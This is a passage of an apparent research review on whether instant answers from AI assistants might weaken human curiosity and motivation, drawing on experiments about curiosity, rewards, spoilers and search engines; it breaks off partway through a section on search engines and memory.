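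Hsiung and colleagues (2023) found something similar with videos of line drawings that gradually turned into familiar objects. According to Duke Today's *What animated taco reveals about curiosity and patience* (2023), people kept watching even though they could press a button to see the answer right away. Their curiosity was high when the drawing could still have become anything, and again when they were close to settling on a single answer. Curiosity was also associated with joy, whereas Loewenstein's theory treats it as a kind of deprivation.

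The two sets of results are compatible because participants could do different things while they waited. Marvin and Shohamy's participants could only look at a cross on the screen for up to 30 seconds. In the other two experiments, people could use the time to work on the answer. People seem to dislike waiting with nothing to do and to enjoy having a chance to work out the answer before they are told it. An assistant removes both the empty wait and that chance, and how much people lose depends on how often they would have used the chance.

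In Metcalfe's experiments, even curious students spent only a few seconds on most questions before asking for the answer. A person typing a question to an assistant has at least that long to try a guess. How the choices are presented may matter more than the speed of the answer. Metcalfe's students saw buttons for a hint and an answer side by side and could choose either with one click. A user can ask an assistant for a hint, but they have to think of it and type the request, while the assistant gives a full reply by default.

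### What happens during the wait

Research on curiosity and memory supports part of Le Cunff's argument that people take in other things while they wait for an answer.

People remember answers better if they were curious about the question. Kang and colleagues unexpectedly invited 16 students to a second session, and 12 came back 11 to 16 days later. Among the questions they had first got wrong, they remembered far more answers to the ones they had been most curious about than to the ones they had been least curious about (d = 1.11). In *Hippocampal convergence during anticipatory midbrain activation promotes subsequent memory formation*, a later brain-imaging experiment, 23 people recalled 63% of the answers they had been more curious about and 40% of the others.

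Kang and colleagues showed people a five-second countdown before each answer and measured their pupils, which widen with arousal and interest. When people were very curious, their pupils began to widen one or two seconds before the answer appeared. They were widest about 0.8 seconds after the answer and back to normal two seconds after it. In a separate group of 19 students, questions that aroused more curiosity produced more activity in the caudate, a part of the brain involved in anticipating rewards.

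Gruber, Gelman and Ranganath (2014) studied the wait for an answer in *States of curiosity modulate hippocampus-dependent learning via the dopaminergic circuit*. Each person saw an unrelated face while waiting for the answer to a trivia question, as *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation* describes. People remembered the faces better, both immediately and a day later, if they had seen them while waiting for an answer they were very curious about. The better memory went with more activity in the hippocampus, which helps to form memories, and in a midbrain region of the reward system. Gruber told Scientific American that "this anticipation was really important" (*Curiosity Prepares the Brain for Better Learning*).

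This is the nearest thing to laboratory support for Le Cunff, but it didn't compare waiting with not waiting. Gruber and his colleagues compared high curiosity with low curiosity, and people waited in both cases. To show that the wait itself is valuable, a researcher would have to answer some questions immediately and others after a delay, show the same faces either way, and find that people remembered more faces after waiting.

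The benefit may also not extend to material more useful than faces. Keller, Salvi and colleagues, including Gruber (2024), found in *States of epistemic curiosity interfere with memory for incidental scholastic facts* that being curious about one thing made people worse at remembering unrelated school facts. This may be because a fact competes for attention with the question a person is still thinking about, while a face needs only a glance. A library reader who comes across a paragraph on Edgar Allan Poe while looking up Olbers' paradox is more like Keller's participants than those who were shown faces, except that Poe is related to the question.

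There is better evidence on what happens when people use a wait to try to answer. Brooks, Whitehead and Köhler (2023), in *When familiarity not novelty motivates information-seeking behaviour*, had people study faces paired with names. Only some participants then had to try to recall the names. Afterwards, participants chose between learning the name of a face they had studied and that of a new face. Recently trying and failing to recall a name made people prefer the faces they had studied. In a further experiment, this preference was strongest when people were moderately confident in the name they had come up with. Similarly, *Lighting the wick in the candle of learning* reports that people become more curious about an answer if they first try to predict it.

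Guessing takes effort, but unlike pressing a key, it makes people think about the question, and it could also make them more curious. Someone who asks an assistant as soon as they have a question skips this step and may care less about the reply. Among the laboratory findings on waiting and effort, the one on guessing is probably the strongest reason to think that instant answers could make people feel less curious. It also suggests that guessing before asking would be an easy remedy.

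### When the answer is coming anyway

Risko, Huh and colleagues (2017) found in *On the prospect of knowing* that adults can also become less persistent at solving problems when they know they will get the solution.

Rett and Walker (2020), in *Knowing when to quit*, tested this with 60 children aged four and five. Each child first had three one-minute puzzles, such as finding six volcanoes in a crowded picture. When the time ran out, the experimenter showed half the children where all the volcanoes were and put the picture away for the others. Then she brought out a toy with buttons and lights, played its tune behind a screen to show that it worked, and said they could play with it for as long as they wanted. She told the first group that when they were done, she would show them how to turn it on, and told the second group that she would put it away.

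The children who expected an answer tried for 56 seconds on average, compared with 94 seconds for the others, a large difference by the usual standards (d of nearly 1). They also pressed, shook or lifted the toy fewer times, 56 compared with 88. They tried slightly fewer different things, 8.2 compared with 10.3, but that difference could be due to chance.

Giving up early was sensible for these children. The experimenter was controlling the toy with a hidden remote, so nothing they did could have turned it on, and the more persistent group spent longer on a hopeless task. Even if the toy had worked, a child who can get the answer by stopping has less reason to go on. Another explanation, which Rett and Walker raise, is that an adult who promises to show a child the solution may be hinting that the child will need help, and children who believe that could lose confidence. An AI assistant probably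 gives no such hint, since it is available for easy and hard questions alike. Rett and Walker didn't ask the children how curious they were, so those who stopped early may have wanted to know how the toy worked just as much as those who kept trying.

Being told part of the answer can have a similar effect. Rett and Walker describe a 2011 experiment by Bonawitz and colleagues in which an adult taught children one feature of a new toy, and the children then explored the rest of it less. The usual explanation is that children assume a teacher would have shown them anything else worth knowing. Consistent with this, six-year-olds in another study explored more when they thought a teacher tended to leave things out. Adults who read a confident, well-organised reply may make the same assumption, much as Frede's participants skipped chapters that a full bar marked as already known.

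None of this tests whether getting answers makes children give up sooner once answers are no longer promised. The children in the first group gave up sooner on a toy whose secret they were about to learn. To test for a later effect, Rett and Walker would have had to show them the volcanoes and then give them a toy without promising to reveal its secret.

### From seconds to years

These experiments are good at detecting immediate reactions. People pursue more answers when getting them takes less time or effort, and they stop trying sooner when they expect to be given the solution. Neither reaction requires any change in the person, so both should appear on the first day that someone uses an AI assistant and last as long as they have it. If these reactions were the only effect, they should disappear soon after the person lost access to the assistant.

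It is much less certain how large the reactions would be. Liquin's online participants pursued 19% more answers when each took about eight seconds less work, and students in her third experiment pursued 13% more when the puzzles were easier. An AI assistant can save someone minutes or hours, and nobody knows whether the increase keeps growing with the time saved or soon levels off. Participants were also there for money or course credit, and some may have skipped questions to finish sooner.

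The experiments can't measure follow-up questions. A student who learned that Bogart starred in *Casablanca* and wondered what else he had been in could only go on to the next question on the list. Trivia tasks therefore provide evidence about how many starting questions people pursue, but not about k, the average number of follow-ups in the earlier calculation.

Liquin's design also can't show whether effects build up over time. Every participant got low-effort and high-effort answers in random order within the same session. If each low-effort answer had made people a little less curious about everything that followed, their curiosity would have fallen equally for both kinds of question, and the two averages would still have matched. Her finding that effort doesn't change curiosity is therefore good evidence about how a person reacts to the question in front of them, but no evidence either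 way about someone who has had easy answers for years. Metcalfe compared curious and incurious moments within the same person, so her experiments can't detect a gradual change either.

The reaction would cause lasting harm only if it turned into a habit or a general belief. Rett and Walker suggest one way this could happen, though they present it as an open question. If adults keep supplying solutions, children may come to see effortful ways of learning as inefficient in general, and stop using them even when no one offers a solution.

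The students in Metcalfe's experiments were between 18 and 28, so they had been able to look up almost any fact with a search engine for much of their lives. They still took hints and tried to work out the answers they were curious about. This is a small clue that the habit of looking things up hadn't removed their wish to find the answer before being told. There was no comparison group without the internet, though, so they may have done this less than their parents would have.

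## What experiments on intrinsic motivation show

Trivia experiments measure how much people want an answer and what they will do to get it. Psychologists who study intrinsic motivation usually measure what people keep doing once nobody is asking them to. That is closer to the worry about AI assistants, which is partly about how people behave when the assistant is gone. But most of these experiments tested payments and prizes, so their results may not apply to receiving answers.

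### Three needs, and what help does to them

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which holds that people naturally tend to explore, play and learn, but that this tendency depends on three psychological needs being met. *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) defines autonomy as the sense that one's actions are one's own, competence as the sense of being effective, and relatedness as the sense of being connected to other people, caring for them and being cared for.

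Help can support or undercut each need. Suppose someone is stuck on a chess problem. If a friend says "look at the bishop," the solver still has to find the winning move and comes away feeling capable. If the friend plays the move instead, the solver gets little sense of their own ability. They at least chose how the puzzle would end if they asked for the move, but they had no such choice if the friend played it while they were still thinking. They may have enjoyed the friend's company either way, which they would miss if they asked an AI assistant instead.

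Deci and Ryan apply the same reasoning to rewards in a part of the theory called cognitive evaluation theory. A reward should weaken intrinsic motivation if it controls people by becoming their reason for doing an activity, and strengthen it if it shows them that they are good at the activity. In *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior*, Deci and Ryan (1987) extend this distinction to events and surroundings in general, so in principle it covers help too.

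### Paid puzzles and promised prizes

Deci reported the founding experiments in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971). In the first, 24 students assembled the pieces of a puzzle called Soma into shapes shown in drawings over three sessions. Halfway through each session, the experimenter made an excuse and left the room for eight minutes. The students could continue with the puzzle, read magazines or do anything else they liked, while an observer secretly timed how long they spent on the puzzle.

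In the original free-choice measure, the person is alone, has other things to do, believes that nobody is watching and gains nothing by continuing, so any time they spend on the puzzle presumably reflects interest in it.

In the second session, Deci offered half the students $1 for each puzzle they solved. In the third, he told them the money had run out. Their free puzzle time then fell below its starting level, and it also fell relative to that of the students he had never paid. If payment simply added to motivation, their time should have returned to where it started. Lavorata, in *Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*, gives the difference between the two groups' changes as 77.6, apparently in seconds, out of a possible 480.

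The result of Deci's first experiment was marginal, with only 12 students in each group. His second experiment was even smaller. He paid one team of four headline writers at a student newspaper 50 cents a headline for three weeks and compared them with an unpaid team of four. After the payments stopped, the unpaid team kept getting faster and the paid team barely improved. In the third experiment he replaced the money with praise, such as "you did very well". Students who were praised kept spending about as much of their free time on the puzzles, while students who got no praise spent less. Ryan and his co-authors, who agree with Deci, concede that a leading journal would probably not publish such shaky findings today.

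Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) gave the idea a better test at a nursery school. They chose the children who had shown the most interest in a new drawing activity, then promised some of them a "good player" award for drawing, surprised others with the same award afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. Days later, they put the drawing materials out during free play. The children who had been promised an award spent about 9% of their time drawing, compared with 17% for those who got nothing and 18% for those who got the award as a surprise. Since the surprised children had received the same award, the promise must have caused the difference.

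### What more than a hundred experiments add up to

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies. A negative d means that people who had received the reward later spent less free time on the activity, or reported less interest in it, than people who hadn't. The third column of figures comes from the rival analyses by Judy Cameron, David Pierce and Robert Eisenberger. The last column comes from *When Do Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Intrinsic Motivation?* (Lehtivuori, 2023), which pooled 142 randomised laboratory experiments.

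| What people received | 1999, free choice | 1999, reported interest | Rival analyses, free choice | 2023, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise or good feedback | 0.33 | 0.31 | An increase | 0.33 |
| A surprise reward | 0.01* | 0.05* | No effect | −0.04* |
| A reward unconnected with doing the task | −0.14* | 0.21* | 0.10* | 0.10* |
| A reward for working on the task | −0.40 | −0.15 | −0.29 | −0.42 |
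| A reward for finishing it | −0.36 | −0.17 | −0.12* | −0.48 |
| A reward for doing it well | −0.28 | −0.01* | −0.13* | −0.24 |

\* Too small or uncertain to distinguish from zero.

A d of −0.40 means the average rewarded person later spent less time on the activity than about two-thirds of the unrewarded people.

Both camps found that praise helps, that unexpected rewards do no harm, and that rewarding people just for working on a task, whether or not they finish it or do it well, reduces the free time they later spend on it. They disagree about rewards for finishing a task or doing it well. Cameron and Pierce (1996), in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, describe a single small negative effect that teachers can easily avoid by rewarding the quality of students' work. Deci and his co-authors reply that the rival analyses left out many relevant studies (they used 8 studies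 of rewards for finishing a task, compared with Deci's 19), included studies without a proper comparison group, and mixed in tasks that were boring to begin with.

Promberger and Marteau, who took no part in the dispute, also trace it mostly to which studies each side counted (*When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, 2013). They find strong evidence that rewards harm motivation, but only for simple tasks that people already liked and did often. For dull tasks, rewards did no harm or helped slightly. On the disputed results, Lehtivuori's newer figures support Deci's position.

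Rewards have changed people's behaviour more reliably than their reported interest, much as Liquin's participants pursued fewer answers without reporting less curiosity. Lehtivuori found no compelling evidence that rewards in general change how interesting people say an activity is, and the −0.17 in the 1999 analysis shrinks to −0.03 if two outlying studies are put back in. Across 17 studies that measured both, free-choice time and reported interest had an average correlation of only 0.35. Free-choice time doesn't measure interest alone, since some people carry on with a puzzle to prove that they can do it.

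A brief experience can change what children choose to do even a week or more after it ends. When experimenters tested children immediately, d was −0.40. It was −0.49 in studies that waited up to a week and −0.53 in those that waited longer, usually up to two weeks. Nearly all the delayed tests used children, however, and hardly anyone has properly studied repeated rewards. Deci and his colleagues found only two studies of repeated rewards with an unrewarded comparison group, and these had a total of nine rewarded participants.

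### Why an answer is not a payment

If Deci's explanation is right, payment weakens intrinsic motivation because it becomes the reason for the activity. An assistant's answer doesn't replace the original reason for asking, because someone who wonders why the night sky is dark already wants the explanation.

A 1975 experiment by Kruglanski and colleagues suggests that it matters a great deal whether a reward is part of the task. It compared money unrelated to the task with money that was part of it, as in a coin-flipping game. Deci and colleagues report that the first kind reduced people's interest (d = −0.87) and the second increased it (d = 3.09). An answer is at least as natural a part of asking a question as winnings are of betting. On that analogy, getting answers should make people like asking more, as Murayama's reward-learning cycle predicts. A single study with such an extreme result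 is weak evidence, but it does count against assuming that an AI assistant affects motivation the same way as the rewards in the table.

The effect of feeling less competent seems more likely to carry over to AI answering. The largest drop in motivation in the 1999 analysis came from seven studies in which people could earn more for doing better and some or all of them got less than the maximum (d = −0.80). The comparison groups in those studies were told nothing about how well they did. In three other studies, both groups learned that they had done badly, and the reward made almost no difference (d = −0.03). Three studies are few, but the pattern suggests that learning they had done badly lowered people's motivation more than the money did.

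An AI assistant's answer can act as negative feedback even when it isn't meant as feedback. A student who spends an hour on a paragraph and then sees an assistant produce a better one in three seconds learns something discouraging about their own writing. Whether this weakens their motivation probably depends on whom they compare themselves with. Few people stopped doing mental arithmetic for fun because calculators were faster, and people still play chess decades after programs became unbeatable. Lehtivuori's estimate for negative verbal feedback, −0.52, is large but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

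Success also seems to be rewarding in itself. Ryan and his co-authors describe a 2010 experiment in which Murayama and others had people in a brain scanner try to stop a stopwatch at the right moment. The brain's reward regions were more active after a success than after a failure, even in people who weren't playing for money. Someone who reads a solution gets the information but not the success. They might still feel successful if they give themselves credit for the assistant's work. Self-determination theory would then predict high motivation while they have the assistant and disappointment when they lose it.

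*Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues, 2025) summarises Langer's argument that heavy dependence on AI threatens all three needs, because people meet them partly by finding and weighing up knowledge for themselves. This is a theoretical argument, not a finding. It is most convincing for people who use an assistant for the parts of their work they enjoy, since Promberger and Marteau found undermining only where people were keen to begin with. A student who gives an assistant a worksheet they hate has little intrinsic motivation to lose.

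### Help that nobody asked for

Someone who types a question has chosen to have it answered, so they keep most of their autonomy. The risk is greater when people get an answer they didn't ask for, such as a summary above the search results or a suggestion that completes a sentence while the writer is still thinking.

Some evidence suggests that people dislike imposed help even when it comes from other people. Deelstra and colleagues (2003) had temporary workers do clerical tasks in a simulated office, where a colleague imposed help on some of them. They mostly reacted badly, but were neutral about the help when they couldn't have solved the problem alone. The experiment shows how unwanted help feels at the time, but not whether it makes people less willing to work on the next problem.

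Julia Leonard and colleagues (2021) found that four- and five-year-olds gave up sooner on a new task after an adult had taken over a hard puzzle and solved it for them. Rett and Walker's experiment couldn't show this because the children who stopped early still expected a solution. In Leonard's study, the help had already ended. The study is probably the closest that research outside AI comes to a withdrawal test, in which people stop being given answers. But when an adult takes over a puzzle, the child may conclude that the adult thinks they can't do it, and adults are unlikely to infer that from a search summary. The study also tested children only minutes after the help, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts for months.

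The wording of praise could also affect intrinsic motivation. In two experiments that Deci and colleagues describe, praise that pressured people, such as "you should keep up the good work", left them with less intrinsic motivation than praise that only told them how they had done. Cameron and Pierce object that most research on this point lacked a group that received no feedback, and that another meta-analysis found no difference. Because the evidence is disputed, it would be premature to redesign assistants' wording around it.

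### Learned industriousness

Eisenberger, one of Deci's opponents in the reward dispute, proposed that hard work feels less unpleasant when reward regularly follows it, and that people then become more willing to work hard on other tasks too. He called this learned industriousness. In a 1983 experiment with Fred Masterson, students who had been made to solve difficult problems later cheated less on an unrelated anagram test than students who had solved easy ones.

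*Reward Salience and Choice in a Controlling Context* contrasts Eisenberger's theory, which predicts that rewards increase motivation, with self-determination theory, which predicts that many rewards reduce it. The two theories raise similar worries about AI assistants, though. Someone who reconciles two explanations of the dark night sky after half an hour of reading is rewarded for effort, while someone who gets the same result by typing one line learns that very little effort is rewarded. If Eisenberger is right, thousands of experiences of the second kind should make hard thinking feel worse, including on problems where no assistant can help.

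The theories differ on whether it matters that a person chose to delegate. Under self-determination theory, someone who freely chooses to delegate a question and feels competent in the subject should stay motivated. Under Eisenberger's theory the choice is irrelevant, because the person still succeeded without effort. His theory also gives more reason for optimism about demanding uses of an assistant, because a programmer who works with one for six hours on something they could never have built alone has been rewarded for a great deal of effort.

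People who spend less time looking things up may put the saved effort into harder questions, which would mean practising industriousness at a higher level. The pessimistic version is weak because it leaves out this possibility, though the theory doesn't predict how often it happens.

### Answers as a cure for frustration

People working without help often struggle and then give up. An hour stuck on a proof or a bug undermines their sense of competence more than a hint would, and they may avoid the subject afterwards. An answer at that point lets them move on to the next part, which they may be able to do themselves. In a survey reported in *Not Just Answers* (2026), students say they use ChatGPT in this way, to get past mental blocks.

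Research on incentives offers a loose parallel. Promberger and Marteau describe a field experiment in which college students received money for going to the gym. After the payments stopped, they went more often than students who had never received any, apparently because they had formed a habit. This suggests that outside help can lead people to do more of something even after the help ends, if they had trouble getting started. Promberger and Marteau also found no sign that incentives undermined motivation for other health-related behaviour, such as giving up smoking.

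Both accounts could be true of the same person in one afternoon. An answer may restore their interest after twenty minutes without progress, but an answer after twenty seconds may deprive them of a success they were about to have. These effects could cancel out in a comparison of people with and without an assistant, leaving an average difference near zero even though both effects are real.

A variation on Deci's method could test whether frustration or losing the chance to succeed does more to weaken motivation. An experimenter would give people puzzles they enjoy, some solvable in a few minutes and some nearly impossible, and randomly assign them to get no help, a full solution at the start, or a full solution only after being stuck for a while. The experimenter would then remove the help, leave the room, and time how long each person spends on new puzzles when there are magazines to read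 instead. If frustration matters more, people who got solutions when stuck should continue longer than those who got no help, especially after the nearly impossible puzzles. If losing the chance to succeed matters more, people who got solutions at the start should stop soonest, and the gap should be widest after the puzzles they could have solved themselves.

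## What studies of spoilers show about knowing the answer early

In spoiler experiments, researchers tell people how a story ends before they read or watch it, then ask what they think of the story. These experiments are one of the few direct tests of getting an answer before pursuing the question. But nearly all of them measure how much people enjoy the story, and very few measure whether people want to keep reading or watching.

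### Readers who liked knowing the ending

In *Story Spoilers Don't Spoil Stories*, Leavitt and Christenfeld (2011) gave 819 students in San Diego short stories by writers such as Agatha Christie, Roald Dahl and John Updike. Four of the stories were mysteries, four ended with an ironic twist and four were more literary. Each student read one story unaltered, one after a separate paragraph that revealed the ending, and one with such a paragraph built in as its opening. In one of the twist stories, a condemned man seems to escape hanging, and the spoiler revealed that he only imagines the escape as the rope tightens.

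Students rated each story from 1 to 10, and in all three genres they gave higher ratings to stories whose endings they already knew. The gap was widest for mysteries (7.29 against 6.60), the genre that spoilers ought to hurt most. Leavitt and Christenfeld concluded that "people are wasting their time avoiding spoilers".

The paragraph had no effect when it was part of the story. Leavitt and Christenfeld think that readers who find an ending on the first page expect the author to reveal something else later. If so, the same information affects people differently depending on whether they think it is the whole answer.

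Leavitt and Christenfeld (2013), in *The fluency of spoilers*, then tried to find out why spoilers helped. They had 331 students rate stories halfway through, using six stories that earlier readers had preferred spoiled. The students still slightly preferred the spoiled versions, so the pleasure of seeing a prediction come true at the end can't be the whole explanation. The students also found the spoiled versions easier to follow (d = 0.21) but no more beautiful, which suggests they weren't simply paying more attention to the prose. Once Leavitt and Christenfeld allowed for ease of reading, the remaining preference for spoiled stories was too small to distinguish from chance.

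Two further experiments used four simple stories from school anthologies. Spoilers made no difference to enjoyment among 240 students, who already found the stories easy. Shorter, plainer spoilers seemed to raise enjoyment a little among another 235 students, but those students didn't find the stories noticeably easier. In the earlier result, only a separate spoiler paragraph raised enjoyment, although one built into the story should make it just as easy to follow. Ease of reading is probably part of the explanation, but it doesn't explain all the results.

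Leavitt and Christenfeld admit that their account could make readers look lazy. They prefer to see them as "curious readers seeking comprehension" who use the ending to understand what leads up to it. For the same reason, someone who already knows that the darkness of the night sky has to do with the age of the universe may get more out of a cosmology textbook's chapter on the subject.

### The replications

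Benjamin Johnson and Judith Rosenbaum ran the first replication and got the opposite result. They had 412 students at a historically Black university in the United States read two very short stories, each after a preview of about 60 words. One preview gave away the ending and the other left it open. The students found the unspoiled stories more enjoyable, more moving and more suspenseful. In the press release *Spoiler alert* (2015), Johnson said the popular belief that spoilers do harm was "actually well-founded and not a myth."

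Levine, Betzner and Autry (2016), in *The Effect of Spoilers on the Enjoyment of Short Stories*, also found that spoilers shown before a story reduced enjoyment, while spoilers shown halfway through had no discernible effect. The researchers tried to follow the original method closely, but Gama Fila (2017), in *Research Bulletin*, points out that they used different stories and spoilers, and that their 215 students read on a computer instead of on paper.

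Two later experiments found no overall effect of spoilers on enjoyment. In *The Effect of Spoiler Types on Enjoyment*, an honours thesis supervised by Levine, Oad (2016) compared all three kinds of spoiler from the earlier studies. In *The Role of Different Spoiler Types in the Experience of Short Stories*, Levine and Raines (2025) gave students either the plot and ending or an interpretation of the story's theme.

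| Experiment | Students | What they read before the spoiled story | Effect on enjoyment (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leavitt and Christenfeld, 2011 | 819 | A paragraph with a theme, the plot and the ending | 0.34 for mysteries, 0.22 for literary stories, 0.18 for twist stories |
| Leavitt and Christenfeld, 2013, classic stories | 331 | The same kind of paragraph | 0.14, halfway through |
| The same, simple stories | 240 | The same kind of paragraph | 0.01* |
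| The same, simple stories and spoilers | 235 | A shorter, plainer paragraph | 0.16* |
| Johnson and Rosenbaum, 2015 | 412 | A preview with the ending, compared with one without | −0.23† |
| Levine and colleagues, 2016 | 215 | One to three sentences giving the ending | Lower |
| Oad, 2016 | 202 | Each of the three kinds above | No significant effect |
| Levine and Raines, 2025 | 326 | The plot and ending, or an interpretation | No significant effect |

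\* Too small or uncertain to distinguish from zero.
† This is the published figure, but the paper's other statistics suggest it should probably be 0.16 or less.

Johnson and Rosenbaum had calculated that they needed 400 readers for a good chance of detecting effects as small as the original ones. The two studies that found no effect had fewer readers, so they could have missed a small effect in either direction, though a large effect is unlikely. Rosenbaum (2025), in *Spoilers and the Narrative Experience*, reviews the research since 2011 and concludes that any effect of spoilers is small and depends heavily on circumstances. She ends by saying that a spoiler is often less bad than readers might think, which differs considerably from what her co-author said ten years earlier.

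### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from what the comparison group read. Leavitt and Christenfeld compared stories that came after an added paragraph with stories that had none. The paragraph gave away the ending, but it also introduced the characters and the theme, which alone might have raised the ratings. There is some evidence for this in their last experiment, where simple stories averaged 6.22 with no paragraph, 6.56 after one that gave away the ending and 6.76 after one that described only the opening, although the gap between the last two could be chance.

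Johnson and Rosenbaum gave readers a preview in both conditions, so the only difference was whether readers knew the ending, and knowing it reduced enjoyment. Levine and his colleagues gave away the ending with hardly any introduction, which also reduced enjoyment. These results would fit if introductions help a little and knowing the ending hurts a little, but that explanation is still a guess. When Oad tested the three kinds of spoiler side by side, none of them raised enjoyment, including the kind modelled on Leavitt and Christenfeld's.

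Genre doesn't explain much so far. The original benefit appeared in three quite different genres. Rosenbaum knows of only one small study that compared genres directly, in which people who knew what was coming enjoyed a superhero film more and a comedy less. Spoilers may make a complicated plot easier to follow, while jokes depend on surprise. But the study used only one film of each kind, so the difference could be due to those particular films. Johnson and Rosenbaum's work on film and television has found only "small, qualified effects", according to the University of Maine's *Spoilers aren’t all rotten, they can enhance thrills for some moviegoers*.

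The evidence on timing is also unclear. A spoiler halfway through the story did not affect Levine's readers, perhaps because they were already absorbed. But when Johnson, Rosenbaum and others interrupted a sequence of horror scenes with a spoiler, viewers found the scenes harder to follow, which affected their enjoyment. Levine and Raines varied the delay between the spoiler and the story and found that it made no difference.

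Need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking, may affect whether people choose spoiled stories more than how they react to them. Johnson and Rosenbaum found that students with a low need for cognition were more inclined to choose spoiled stories but didn't enjoy them any more. People who like working things out might be expected to lose more when someone does it for them, and in the 2016 experiment by Levine and colleagues, students with a higher need for cognition did enjoy unspoiled stories more. But in Levine and Raines's larger experiment, people who liked thinking enjoyed the stories more whether or not they knew the ending.

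Which part of the answer people get may matter more. Rosenbaum describes an experiment by Yan and Tsang with a short film. People who had learned the ending expected to enjoy the film less, but the spoiler had very little effect on their enjoyment. People who had learned about events along the way, but not the ending, didn't expect to enjoy it less, but they did. People who know how a story ends can still wonder how it gets there, which may be why audiences still go to films about famous historical events. An AI assistant usually gives both the conclusion and a step-by-step explanation. Yan and Tsang's results suggest that the explanation could reduce the pleasure of finding out more than the conclusion does, but they come from a single experiment with a film.

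### Spoilers and cinema tickets

Ryoo, Wang and Lu (2021), in *Do Spoilers Really Spoil?*, studied whether spoilers keep people from going to see a film, rather than how spoilers affect enjoyment. They collected 140,869 reviews of 993 films released in the United States from 2013 to 2017 from IMDb, a film website that labels reviews containing spoilers. They used software to identify the topics typical of labelled reviews, then used those topics to score how much of the plot each film's spoiler reviews gave away.

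When spoiler reviews gave away more, the film earned slightly more afterwards. The elasticity was 0.06, so a 10% higher score for how much the reviews gave away was associated with about 0.6% more revenue. The share of reviews that contained spoilers made no difference.

Ryoo and colleagues think that spoilers help people judge whether a film is worth seeing. The link between spoiler reviews and box office revenue fits this explanation, because it was stronger for films that people presumably knew less about, such as those with a limited release, little advertising or middling ratings. The link also weakened after December 2017, when IMDb began hiding spoiler reviews behind an extra click and showing the most helpful reviews first. Revenue figures alone can't prove the explanation, because an interesting plot may attract both detailed reviews and larger audiences.

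They therefore ran two online experiments, with 513 and 220 participants after excluding people who had seen the film. Everyone read one review with a spoiler and one without, but in half the cases one sentence of the spoiler review gave away more. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to see the film in a cinema. Among people who knew little about the film, the more revealing sentence raised the average rating from 3.47 to 3.94 for a thriller (d ≈ 0.27) and from 2.96 to 3.78 for an animated film (d ≈ 0.53). The sentence had no significant effect on people who had first watched a more informative video.

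So an early answer can make people more eager to pursue something when it settles whether the thing is worth the trouble. An assistant's summary of a book could likewise send people to the book, or it could be enough for them. Hardly anyone treats a plot summary as a substitute for a film, but a summary of a popular science book may contain most of what a reader wanted from it.

### Enjoying an answer and wanting to go on

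Spoilers could affect how much people enjoy a story, how much suspense they feel, and whether they want to continue. These effects don't always occur together. For example, a satisfying last chapter can give a reader great pleasure and end their wish to read on. Similarly, someone may enjoy a good explanation of Olbers' paradox and stop there, or be annoyed by a poor one and keep searching. Enjoying answers might still lead people to ask more questions later, as the reward-learning cycle predicts. But whether they follow up the current question depends on their wish to continue, so most spoiler research is weak evidence about inquiry.

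Suspense is closer to curiosity than enjoyment is, because it depends on not knowing what will happen. Johnson and Rosenbaum found that spoilers reduced suspense slightly (d = 0.15), and some of the spoilers Oad tested reduced it without changing overall enjoyment. But suspense also includes fear for the characters, and people sometimes want less of it.

Brookes, Rosenbaum and Ellithorpe (2024), in *Spoilers as Self-Protection*, had 189 students watch a television episode in which an alien takes the place of a boy's father. The researchers stopped the episode as the alien closed in on the boy and offered the students a review with or without spoilers. Students who were more worried about the characters, and in turn about how the episode would make them feel, were more likely to choose the spoilers. Those who chose them reported about as much enjoyment and suspense at the end as those who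 didn't. Because the students chose for themselves, the comparison can't show how spoilers would have affected those who declined them. But it does show that someone may ask for an answer early to get rid of an unpleasant feeling and still be interested in the rest.

The wish to continue is the least studied of the three. The nearest measure comes from Johnson and Rosenbaum, who had the same 412 students read eight previews and rate how much they wanted to read each full story "right now". Previews that gave away the ending scored almost exactly the same as those that didn't (d = 0.01). This is modest evidence that knowing the ending doesn't make people less interested in reading a story. But the ratings measure the wish to start a story rather than continue one, and the students knew they wouldn't have to read any of the eight.

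A better test would let people stop reading whenever they liked and record how far they got. Some researchers may already have rough data of this kind. Rosenbaum reports that when experimenters use whole television episodes, many participants don't finish, and the researchers exclude them from the analysis. Excluding them makes sense in a study of enjoyment, but these participants reveal the most about the wish to continue. If more of them had dropped out after a spoiler than without one, it would suggest the spoiler had weakened their interest.

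Even a clear result would apply only partly to AI assistants. Someone who learns that the murderer is the apparent victim still has the novel to read, whereas someone who learns that Venus is the hottest planet may have everything they wanted. Most participants also hadn't asked for the spoiler and couldn't choose a hint instead, which Metcalfe's curious students often did.

The comparison between spoilers and early answers works best for questions where how the answer was found is as interesting as the answer itself. A person who knows that the universe has a finite age can still wonder how anyone worked that out, much as a reader who knows the murderer can wonder how Poirot will catch them. The comparison works worst for isolated facts, such as the name of a half-remembered actor, which often leave nothing more to wonder about.

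## What search engines did to memory, confidence and the habit of looking things up

Nobody has used AI assistants for decades, but many people have been able to look up almost any fact with a search engine since about 2000. Psychologists have mostly asked whether searching makes people remember less, look things up more readily, or think they know more than they do. Any of these could affect curiosity, but overconfidence has the most direct link, because people who think they already know something have little reason to wonder about it.

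### Remembering what the computer will keep

The best-known work is by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011), in *Google Effects on Memory*, who ran four experiments with university students.

The first experiment tested whether hard questions make people think of computers. Students answered easy or hard trivia questions, then pressed a key to show whether each word they saw was red or blue. People tend to be slower to name a word's colour when its meaning is on their mind. After hard questions, the students took about 120 milliseconds longer to respond to computer words, such as "modem", than to words like "piano". After easy questions, the gap was about 45 milliseconds. Sparrow and colleagues concluded that not knowing an answer makes people think of searching for it.

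In the second experiment, students typed trivia statements, such as "An ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain", into a computer. Half believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. Those who believed the statements would be erased later recalled more. Telling students to memorise the statements made no clear difference.

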